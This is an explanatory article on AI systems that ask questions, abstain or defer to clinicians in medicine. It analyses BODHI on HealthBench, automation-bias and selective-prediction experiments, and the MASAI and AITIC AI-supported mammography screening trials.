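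In the example on the download page, a user types that they have chest pain. The reply includes a question about shortness of breath, a suggestion to take 325 mg of aspirin if they aren't allergic, and an instruction to call 911 immediately if the pain spreads to the arm or jaw. A heart attack doesn't always cause spreading pain, so a strict severity rule would bring in a person straight away. The aspirin could also be dangerous for someone like the man with the bleeding ulcer, who may not be allergic to it. The software's instructions for the second run call for specific doses and timeframes, which make correct advice more useful but also increase the harm from mistakes.

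BODHI can change every reply even though it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a hospital that adds it has to test the model again, as it would after retraining.

### The test behind the 97%

The test used 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. The full benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026). Some criteria deduct points, so a score of zero doesn't mean the answers were entirely wrong. Arslan and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models five times on every case.

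| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini, without and with BODHI | GPT-4o-mini, without and with BODHI |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a clarifying question | 7.8% and 97.3% | 0.0% and 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% and 19.1% | 0.0% and 2.2% |
| Communication quality | About 12 points lower with BODHI | About 12 points lower with BODHI |

The models asked far more questions with BODHI, and the increase held up across the five runs. The gain in quality is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini went from never asking questions to asking them in almost three-quarters of its replies, but its score rose by only 2.2 points, so asking questions evidently isn't enough to make an answer good. Even GPT-4.1-mini's score of 19.1% is low. OpenAI reports HealthBench Hard scores of 31.6% for o3 and 46.2% for GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode. The comparison is rough because those scores don't come from the same 200-case test,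 but choosing a stronger model may improve quality more than adding BODHI to a weak one. BODHI might also improve a strong model, or it might add little to one that already asks questions when it should.

Arslan and colleagues also report effect sizes of 16.38 and 19.54 for questions, measured as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the data. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. If we count each reply as having a question or not, GPT-4.1-mini's d is about 4. The published values probably compare averages of whole runs, which vary much less than single replies. They are good evidence that the effect is repeatable, but they don't measure how much patients would benefit.

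The results may also depend on the version tested. An earlier release of the software listed a rise from 0.0% to 24.2% on HealthBench Hard, well above either gain in the published test. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, the listed gain was much smaller, from 85.0% to 88.3%.

The researchers regard the loss in communication quality as an expected trade-off. They argue that confident statements sound more polished than hedged replies full of questions, so the benchmark may give lower scores to the behaviour that makes AI safer. This is plausible, but physicians wrote the criteria and may have had good reason to prefer a reply they could read quickly. Having clinicians use both kinds of reply would help to settle whether the hedged ones are worse in practice.

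No patients or practising clinicians took part in the test. *When humility becomes code* (Choi, 2026) refers to 1,000 clinical cases, but these are the 200 written cases counted five times. HealthBench marks a single reply, so nobody answered the clarifying questions, and we don't know whether the answers would have led to better diagnoses. Lange says the next step is to try BODHI in real clinical work. Celi's team plans to build it into systems based on the MIMIC records and introduce it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

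Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, report benefits from chatbots that ask users for context, based on four studies at Google with 163 people in total. These results make it more likely that BODHI's questions could help patients, but they provide little evidence about whether intensive care doctors would want them.

### Whether a machine can be humble

Choi, a theologian, objects that BODHI produces the signals of humility without the trait. She distinguishes humble behaviour, which people can learn and programmers can evidently code, from a lasting disposition, which a system with no self can't have. She also worries that people often mistake the signals for the trait. Doctors already trust AI partly because it sounds confident, and a well-placed "I'm not sure" might make them trust the rest of a reply more than it deserves.

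Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, makes a related point about curiosity. As a medical student, she asked a patient with abdominal pain the standard questions and concluded that it was irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions, noticed that the patient was looking at the floor, and gently asked what was on her mind. The patient said her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. The likely diagnosis stayed the same, but they could discuss the patient's fears and her future cancer screening. A count of clarifying questions would barely distinguish the two interviews, because the supervisor asked only one more than the student.

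The editorial in Bioethics Today argues that an AI system can be called humble in a derivative sense if it reliably shows restraint, even though it can't possess virtues because it lacks consciousness and moral agency. This argument draws on the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who ties virtue to action. People can check whether a system shows restraint without knowing what happens inside it. The editorial also requires competence, because cautious wording can't make up for a poor prediction, and warns that too much caution can mislead as badly as too little.

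This seems the more useful standard for a hospital, but it requires the model to show restraint at the right times. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and 97 come with a question. Even if the three without a question are all correct, 30 of the other 97 are wrong, or 31%, so a question barely helps the doctor judge whether to trust the answer. If the hospital treated every question as a deferral, coverage would fall to 3%. According to Critical Data's page, models should ask nearly always, and that may be right for cases as hard as these. But a model that also asked nearly always in easy cases would only be following an instruction to ask.

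*Beyond overconfidence* cites a 2007 experiment with rats that suggests a better test. The rats had to judge whether a sound was short or long, and could decline a trial in return for a smaller but certain reward. They declined more often when the sounds were hard to tell apart, and did worse on hard trials when they could not decline. The experiment measured only behavior, so it didn't require deciding whether rats can be humble. A similar test of BODHI would mix easy and hard cases. It would check whether BODHI asks questions and escalates less often in the easy cases, and whether its answers are more often right when it does neither.

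## What clinicians do when the model abstains

In the worked example, clinicians erred on 8% of patients over 80, and the calculation assumed that this rate would stay the same after the hospital stopped using the model for that group. Tests that use old records or simulated doctors, such as those of CoDoC and the Vanderbilt auditors, likewise assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would if the hospital had no model. But a doctor who learns that the model abstained may conclude that the case is hard, or take the abstention as a hint.

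### How wrong predictions sway clinicians

The main reason to hide a doubtful prediction is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured it in 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath, and diagnosed the cause. Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with a picture of the X-ray areas it had relied on, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working unaided. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding pictures to the biased predictions did little to recover the loss, even though the pictures could have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong areas.

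Doctors trained in AI can still trust it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half had access to accurate suggestions for all six cases, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, an essay by the academic physician Bihorac (2026), describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never been shown.

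Physicians with access to the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI. If the flawed advice didn't affect those who never looked at it, it lowered the scores of those who did by about 17 points rather than 12. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

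Experience helps more, though not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% and 46% correctly. Few products in use would be wrong this often, and rarer errors might damage a radiologist's judgement less or be harder to notice.

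### The experiment with 259 clinicians

If wrong predictions do this much harm, hiding them should bring clinicians back to their unaided accuracy. Jabbour's group at the University of Michigan tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them, or none. The researchers wrote up 45 real cases, each with a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the true causes.

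Each clinician assessed nine of these patients, rating from 0 to 100 how likely each disease was to be contributing, with 50 or more counting as a diagnosis. They then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that rid the body of fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. The first three patients, shown without AI and before the survey mentioned a model, provided the baseline. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's scores for all three diseases. The remaining 134 saw some of the scores and a notice that "the model **defers** to you" in place of the others. For example, they might see 85 for heart failure and 20 for COPD, but only the notice for pneumonia. Before starting, these clinicians had to tick a statement that, when it deferred, the model might or might not believe the patient had the disease, and that they should judge for themselves.

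The researchers already knew the right answers and used them to choose which predictions to withhold. According to the main text, the rule withheld every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. The appendix figures don't quite match this. Of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), the rule withheld 28, about three of them correct. But the 107 it never withheld were right only 91% of the time, so about ten wrong predictions must have been shown. The main results concern only decisions about the 28, so this discrepancy shouldn't change them much.

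| Decisions about the 28 predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Disease diagnosed when absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (26–62) | 21% (10–37) |
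| Disease missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Treatment figures come from the latest version of the paper and diagnosis figures from the first.)

The latest version, from 2026, prioritizes treatment because treatment is what affects patients, although the preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy. It also compares clinicians who had and hadn't used AI at work. Its statistical model now allows for differences between the three diseases, which widens the intervals. The intervals overlap a great deal, but the analysis can still detect differences because it accounts for repeated decisions by the same clinicians about the same patients.

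Treatment accuracy fell 12 points below baseline when clinicians saw the model's predictions, nearly all of which were wrong. When the model abstained instead, accuracy was five points higher, and the remaining gap from baseline was not statistically significant. The improvement came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians left out a needed drug as often when the model abstained as when it gave a prediction, and the increase over baseline was statistically significant.

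The diagnosis figures show how accuracy can recover while clinicians miss more disease. In 100 decisions about patients with the disease and 100 about patients without it, clinicians at the baseline rates would miss 39 sick patients and diagnose 27 healthy ones with the disease, for a total of 66 errors. With abstention, they would miss 46 sick patients and wrongly diagnose 21 healthy ones, for a total of 67. Judged by accuracy alone, abstention would appear to restore baseline performance. However, the increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, so the evidence that abstention leads to omissions comes mainly from the treatment results.

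For the treatments, the same calculation gives 71 errors without AI, 96 with the predictions shown and 83 with abstention. The researchers argue that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure. Counting each missed treatment twice raises the totals to 102, 137 and 125, so abstention still does better than showing the predictions but worse than having no AI.

That comparison leaves out the 107 predictions that were mostly correct. On those, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% when the model sometimes abstained. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracies of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital could therefore reasonably prefer the abstaining model to either alternative and still worry about patients whose treatment is missed.

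### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Part of the increase might have nothing to do with the notice. Clinicians always assessed the first three patients without AI, and no group assessed the last six without it. Clinicians may have become tired or hurried as the survey went on, and missed treatments rose by about ten points in both groups. Tiredness can't explain the whole increase, because clinicians didn't miss more treatments on the later patients when the predictions were mostly correct, though those predictions may have hidden its effect. A third group that assessed all nine patients without AI would have shown how much of the increase came from the notice.

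If the notice was responsible, clinicians may have read it as a weak "no". They had all ticked a statement that said otherwise, but they couldn't continue the survey without doing so, so the tick is only weak evidence against this explanation. The two scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from pneumonia. When a model gives heart failure a score of 85 and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure can look like the complete answer. Clinicians had to enter a number for pneumonia, so they can't have forgotten it, but they may have given it less thought. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. A test in which the model sometimes abstained on all three diseases could help, because clinicians would then have no other scores to distract them.

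The researchers also suggest that clinicians took abstention as a sign of difficulty and switched to slower, more analytical thinking, which some studies associate with more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these patients as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. But if the notice had only made them worse at the task, they should also have given more unneeded treatments, and they gave about as many as before. The diagnosis figures fit better with clinicians wanting stronger evidence before diagnosing a disease when the model had abstained. That would produce fewer false diagnoses and more missed ones, as the table shows, though the intervals are too wide to be sure of this pattern.

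Experience with AI may affect how clinicians respond when the model abstains. Among clinicians who had never used AI at work, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the model abstained. Among the about 30% of the sample who had used it, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. The second group is small and the groups may differ in other ways, so the results don't show that training clinicians in what abstention means would help, though they are a reason to test it.

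### How far the result carries over to a hospital

The withholding rule is the least realistic part of the experiment. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong, because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose which ones to withhold. Under the Mayo Clinic's trust score, only 34.5% of the deferred predictions were wrong. A real gate would therefore often withhold correct predictions, and the experiment shows little about how clinicians would do without them. The researchers' choice was sensible because it let them measure how people react to abstention separately from the faults of a particular gate. Their 55% is best read as the result for a nearly perfect gate.

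The rest of the setting was artificial too. Clinicians spent about 20 minutes on nine written cases, at their own pace and with no patient at risk. On a ward they might be more careful, or they might have four other patients and hardly read the notice. They could also examine the patient again or order another test. The survey recorded only one decision per case, whereas a doctor who withholds diuretics at noon can give them at six if the patient is still struggling to breathe. Doctors would correct some omissions this way, but six hours without antibiotics could already harm a patient with pneumonia.

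### What the notice says

An earlier experiment found that telling people a model had deferred could make them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

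People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the notice may have made them concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy, with or without the notice. People relied on the prediction most when they were unsure, and the photographs the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too. Compared with no message, a correct prediction shown without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

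This result may differ from the Michigan one because people had to answer only one yes-or-no question about each photograph, so no other predictions on the screen competed for their attention. The baselines also differ. People who saw a photograph with no message already knew that they were working with an AI, while the Michigan clinicians made their baseline decisions before they had heard of one. A notice that the model has abstained might lead to better decisions than an unexplained blank, but still worse ones than having no model. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their findings will hold for other tasks or for experts.

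The experiment's figures suggest showing a doubtful prediction only when the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases, because a correct prediction gains 5.1 points and a wrong one loses 8.7. In the experiment the model was right on exactly half, by design. It was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions on all of them would have lost less than one point, not the roughly two points that the experiment implies. The Mayo model was right about 65.5% of the patients its rule deferred, just above that threshold. Hospitals should not base policy on a test of volunteers looking for zebras, but they could measure the same gain and loss with their own clinicians. The result would also be relevant to BODHI, which still displays the doubtful answer.

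Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Some received advice on every decision, while others saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. This second group had been told that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help. Everyone received good advice on the last two decisions. Among the 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3% of those with the abstaining adviser switched to the option it recommended, against 38.2% of those whose adviser never abstained. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with abstention (68.1% against 73.4%), a difference that could be due to chance.

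Doctors probably resemble the confident group, so they might be more willing to accept predictions from a model that sometimes abstains. The Michigan clinicians did at least as well with the mostly correct predictions when the model abstained on other cases. But greater acceptance helps only if the advice is good, as it always was in the financial experiment. A clinician who concludes that the model predicts only when it is right will be less likely to catch the confident errors that no gate blocks.

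### Handing over a deferred case

A hospital that wants clinicians to think for themselves could ask for their opinion before showing them anything from the model. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 US physicians in which reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order did affect the AI's answers, which included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given the physician's list beforehand, compared with 3% when it went first. So a language model that reads the doctor's notes before giving a second opinion may mostly be repeating the doctor's. In another experiment Bihorac cites, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an AI that grew steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

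When a model defers a case, the system could show the clinician a question instead of just a notice of deferral. Some indirect evidence comes from a trial with Chinese medical students, also described by Bihorac. One AI tool gave them answers on request, and another only prompted them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access to the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questions alone solved a difficult case, against 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The trial measured learning, not performance on the case at hand, and more than a fifth of the randomized students were missing from the analysis. Still, a clinician who gets only a notice of deferral is in much the same position as the students who worked without AI, and they did worst. In the Michigan experiment, a question such as "what would make you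 treat for pneumonia?" could have replaced the notice without revealing the prediction.

Clinicians may also need to know what kinds of cases the model sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on the task of finding a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Of the training images, 3.2% showed one. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in training, it appeared in 12% to 15% of the images sent to the human reader, about four times its share of all images.

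Pesenti and colleagues tested how an uneven mix of cases affects people's judgments by asking 226 volunteers to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some saw equal numbers of each, and others saw nine of one kind for every one of the other. Volunteers who saw an uneven mix did worse on the common kind, whereas airport screeners tend to overlook rare dangerous objects. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of them correctly, compared with 72% among those who saw an even mix. After a long run of identical answers, volunteers were more likely to be wrong when they switched, as though they had begun to doubt that so many in a row could be the same.

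Radiologists are used to long runs of normal scans, so they may be less easily unsettled. But their expectations come from the usual mix of cases, and a gate changes that mix without their knowledge. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. For the X-rays, clinicians could be told that about one in seven of the deferred images shows a collapsed lung. None of the volunteers received such a warning, so its effect is unknown.

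## A randomized trial of sending high-risk mammograms to two radiologists

The recent MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) ran inside the national screening programme at four sites in south-west Sweden. Almost every mammogram in the AI group came with a risk score, so radiologists knew what sort of case they were about to read. The AI affected which women radiologists called back for tests, and the researchers then waited at least two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

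European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and the UK also uses it. At the Swedish sites, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and in difficult cases two radiologists meet to decide together whether to recall the woman. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. This gain is small for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

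### How the score allocated readers

A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after staff had taken her mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. The table shows what happened next, with figures from the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, about half of whom were in the AI group.

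| AI score | Readers | What the readers saw | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | One | Score | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Score and marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 (high risk) | Two | Score and marks | 2,875 | 208 |
| No score | Two | Neither | 306 | 0 |

The marks showed suspicious spots, each with a rating from 1 to 98. Radiologists first read the mammogram without the marks, then switched them on. The software also flagged mammograms with scores above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

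### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, and others grew later. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

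| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

(The numbers of interval cancers follow from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.)

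The radiologists did 44% less reading, as in the interim analysis. For the 40,000 women in the AI group at that stage, Lång and colleagues estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers had decided that up to 20% more interval cancers would be acceptable given the work saved, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. The trial does not rule out an increase of that size or establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

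The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

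Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of that gap. If it doesn't explain the rest, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Either radiologists found them early, in which case the control group's total should catch up at the next screening round, or some would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Early detection is plausible because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the type most likely to stay harmless, did not increase.

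Sensitivity improved across age groups and levels of breast density. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it for women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see. Sensitivity for in situ cancers did not improve (90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it), even though screening found 68 of them in the AI group and 45 in the control group. Few in situ cancers are found between screenings, so sensitivity measured this way is high however many the screening misses.

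The trial did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population it drew on had an immigrant background, so nobody can check whether the arrangement served some ethnic groups worse. The AI group also had fewer detected invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, than the control group (31 against 40). The difference could easily be due to chance, but a smaller Spanish study of AI-supported reading also found fewer of these cancers.

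### Why routing alone can't explain the result

Women with a score of 10 had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as they would have in the control group, while nearly everyone else had one reader instead of two. If the software had only assigned readers, radiologists should have found about as many cancers in the AI group as in the control group, or slightly fewer.

The radiologists in the AI group also had the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%. Lång and colleagues showed the scores to influence the readers. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, suggests that such help can work without routing. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that a single radiologist read each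 mammogram in that study, and that cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI support.

Routing may still have helped indirectly. It put the high-risk mammograms on a separate list, where radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 women, compared with about one in 200 in the control group. People, like the airport screeners mentioned earlier, tend to overlook things they rarely see, so a list with more cancers may have kept radiologists alert. Practice may have helped too. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps to trust it more.

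Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that, to learn more, her team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms. If the extra cancers are mainly in women with a score of 10, the number of readers can't explain them, because those women had two readers in both groups. That result still wouldn't show how much the scores, the marks and the instruction each contributed. Measuring the effect of routing alone would require a trial in which the software assigned readers but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

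### How MASAI differs from restricting a model's predictions

MASAI did not use a restricted prediction space, so no group of women was excluded from the model's predictions. A radiologist read every mammogram and made the decision. The trial came closest to deferral with the 0.7% of mammograms that the software failed to score, which then got ordinary double reading.

MASAI also selected cases differently from CoDoC. In its retrospective test on mammograms, CoDoC deferred cases to radiologists when the model's score was one at which radiologists had outperformed it. MASAI assigned a second radiologist to the women whom the software rated most likely to have cancer, whether or not its scores were reliable for them. If the software wrongly gave a woman with cancer a score of 2, only one radiologist read her mammogram, and that radiologist had seen the score.

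Some women with cancer would get only a single reading under MASAI's rule, though it is hard to say how many of their cancers anyone could have found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian comparison, reports that the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore get a single reading. Many of them may not have been visible at the time, since studies cited by Lång and colleagues found that only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

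Radiologists still used their own judgment when scores were high. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 38.9% of the women the software had flagged as extra high risk, and false alarms hardly rose. It is harder to tell whether low scores made them less careful. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which ones were visible.

### Low-risk mammograms that no radiologist reads

In the interim analysis, six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found were in the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7. Leaving those women's mammograms to the software would have cut the remaining reading by about two-thirds and missed up to six cancers. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this arrangement with the same version of Transpara.

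OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The software labelled mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every mammogram also had standard double reading without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone. This paired design let the researchers count cancers that one method found and the other missed.

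| Outcome | AI clears low-risk scans | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read by radiologists | 11,384 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers found only by the other method | 24 | 54 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI arrangement missed 24 cancers, 11 of them in scans the software had cleared. The software cleared 19,917 scans, so its known error rate was about one in 1,800. Clearing the same number of scans at random would have missed about 160 cancers.

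ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. Another 13 cancers also went undetected under the AI arrangement, so the fair comparison is 24 with 54. That still favours AI, but the additional cancers were detected in scans that radiologists read with its support. Clearing scans without a human reader can only reduce the number of cancers found. A programme could keep most of the gain and miss fewer cancers by having one radiologist read the low-risk scans, as in MASAI.

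But that would take a lot of time. The two radiologists made 39,834 readings of the cleared scans to find those 11 cancers. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 72 hours per cancer. In 91% of the missed cases, only one of the two readers had spotted the cancer, according to ScreenPoint Medical, so a single reader would probably have found about half of them.

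Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into thin slices. The reported workload figures imply that the software missed about one known cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. A hospital might therefore limit the software's inputs by letting it clear only ordinary mammograms. But radiologists can see some tumours on tomosynthesis that an ordinary mammogram hides, so the lower miss rate on ordinary mammograms may partly reflect cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists could see. Interval cancers could help settle this, but AITIC can't show how many there would be under each arrangement, because women got the benefit of both.

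The recall rate also rose by a relative 14.8%, well over the 5% the trial allowed, so the AI arrangement failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Recalls rose after ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same after tomosynthesis.

In MASAI's interim analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that lets software clear mammograms would need to send women with symptoms to a clinician whatever their score.

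A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues comes closer to using a confidence threshold. The software would call a mammogram normal, or recall the woman, only when it was confident, and two radiologists would read the rest, according to Healthcare in Europe. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers tested this on 41,469 old mammograms, in which screening had found 332 cancers. The software would have missed one of those cancers. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that radiologists' workload would have fallen by 38%, with similar rates of recall and detection. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, Verboom said "we're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram.

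Old tomosynthesis scans from Norway suggest that radiologists' reading could be reduced further, but with more cancers missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes an analysis of 30,724 examinations in which sending only high-risk scans to radiologists could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

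Hospitals can't yet adopt the Córdoba arrangement as an approved use of Transpara. In March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical stated that Transpara's American clearance and European certificate covered it only as an aid to a doctor reading the scan. Letting the software clear mammograms on its own would go beyond its intended use, as would using DERM on a 15-year-old's mole.
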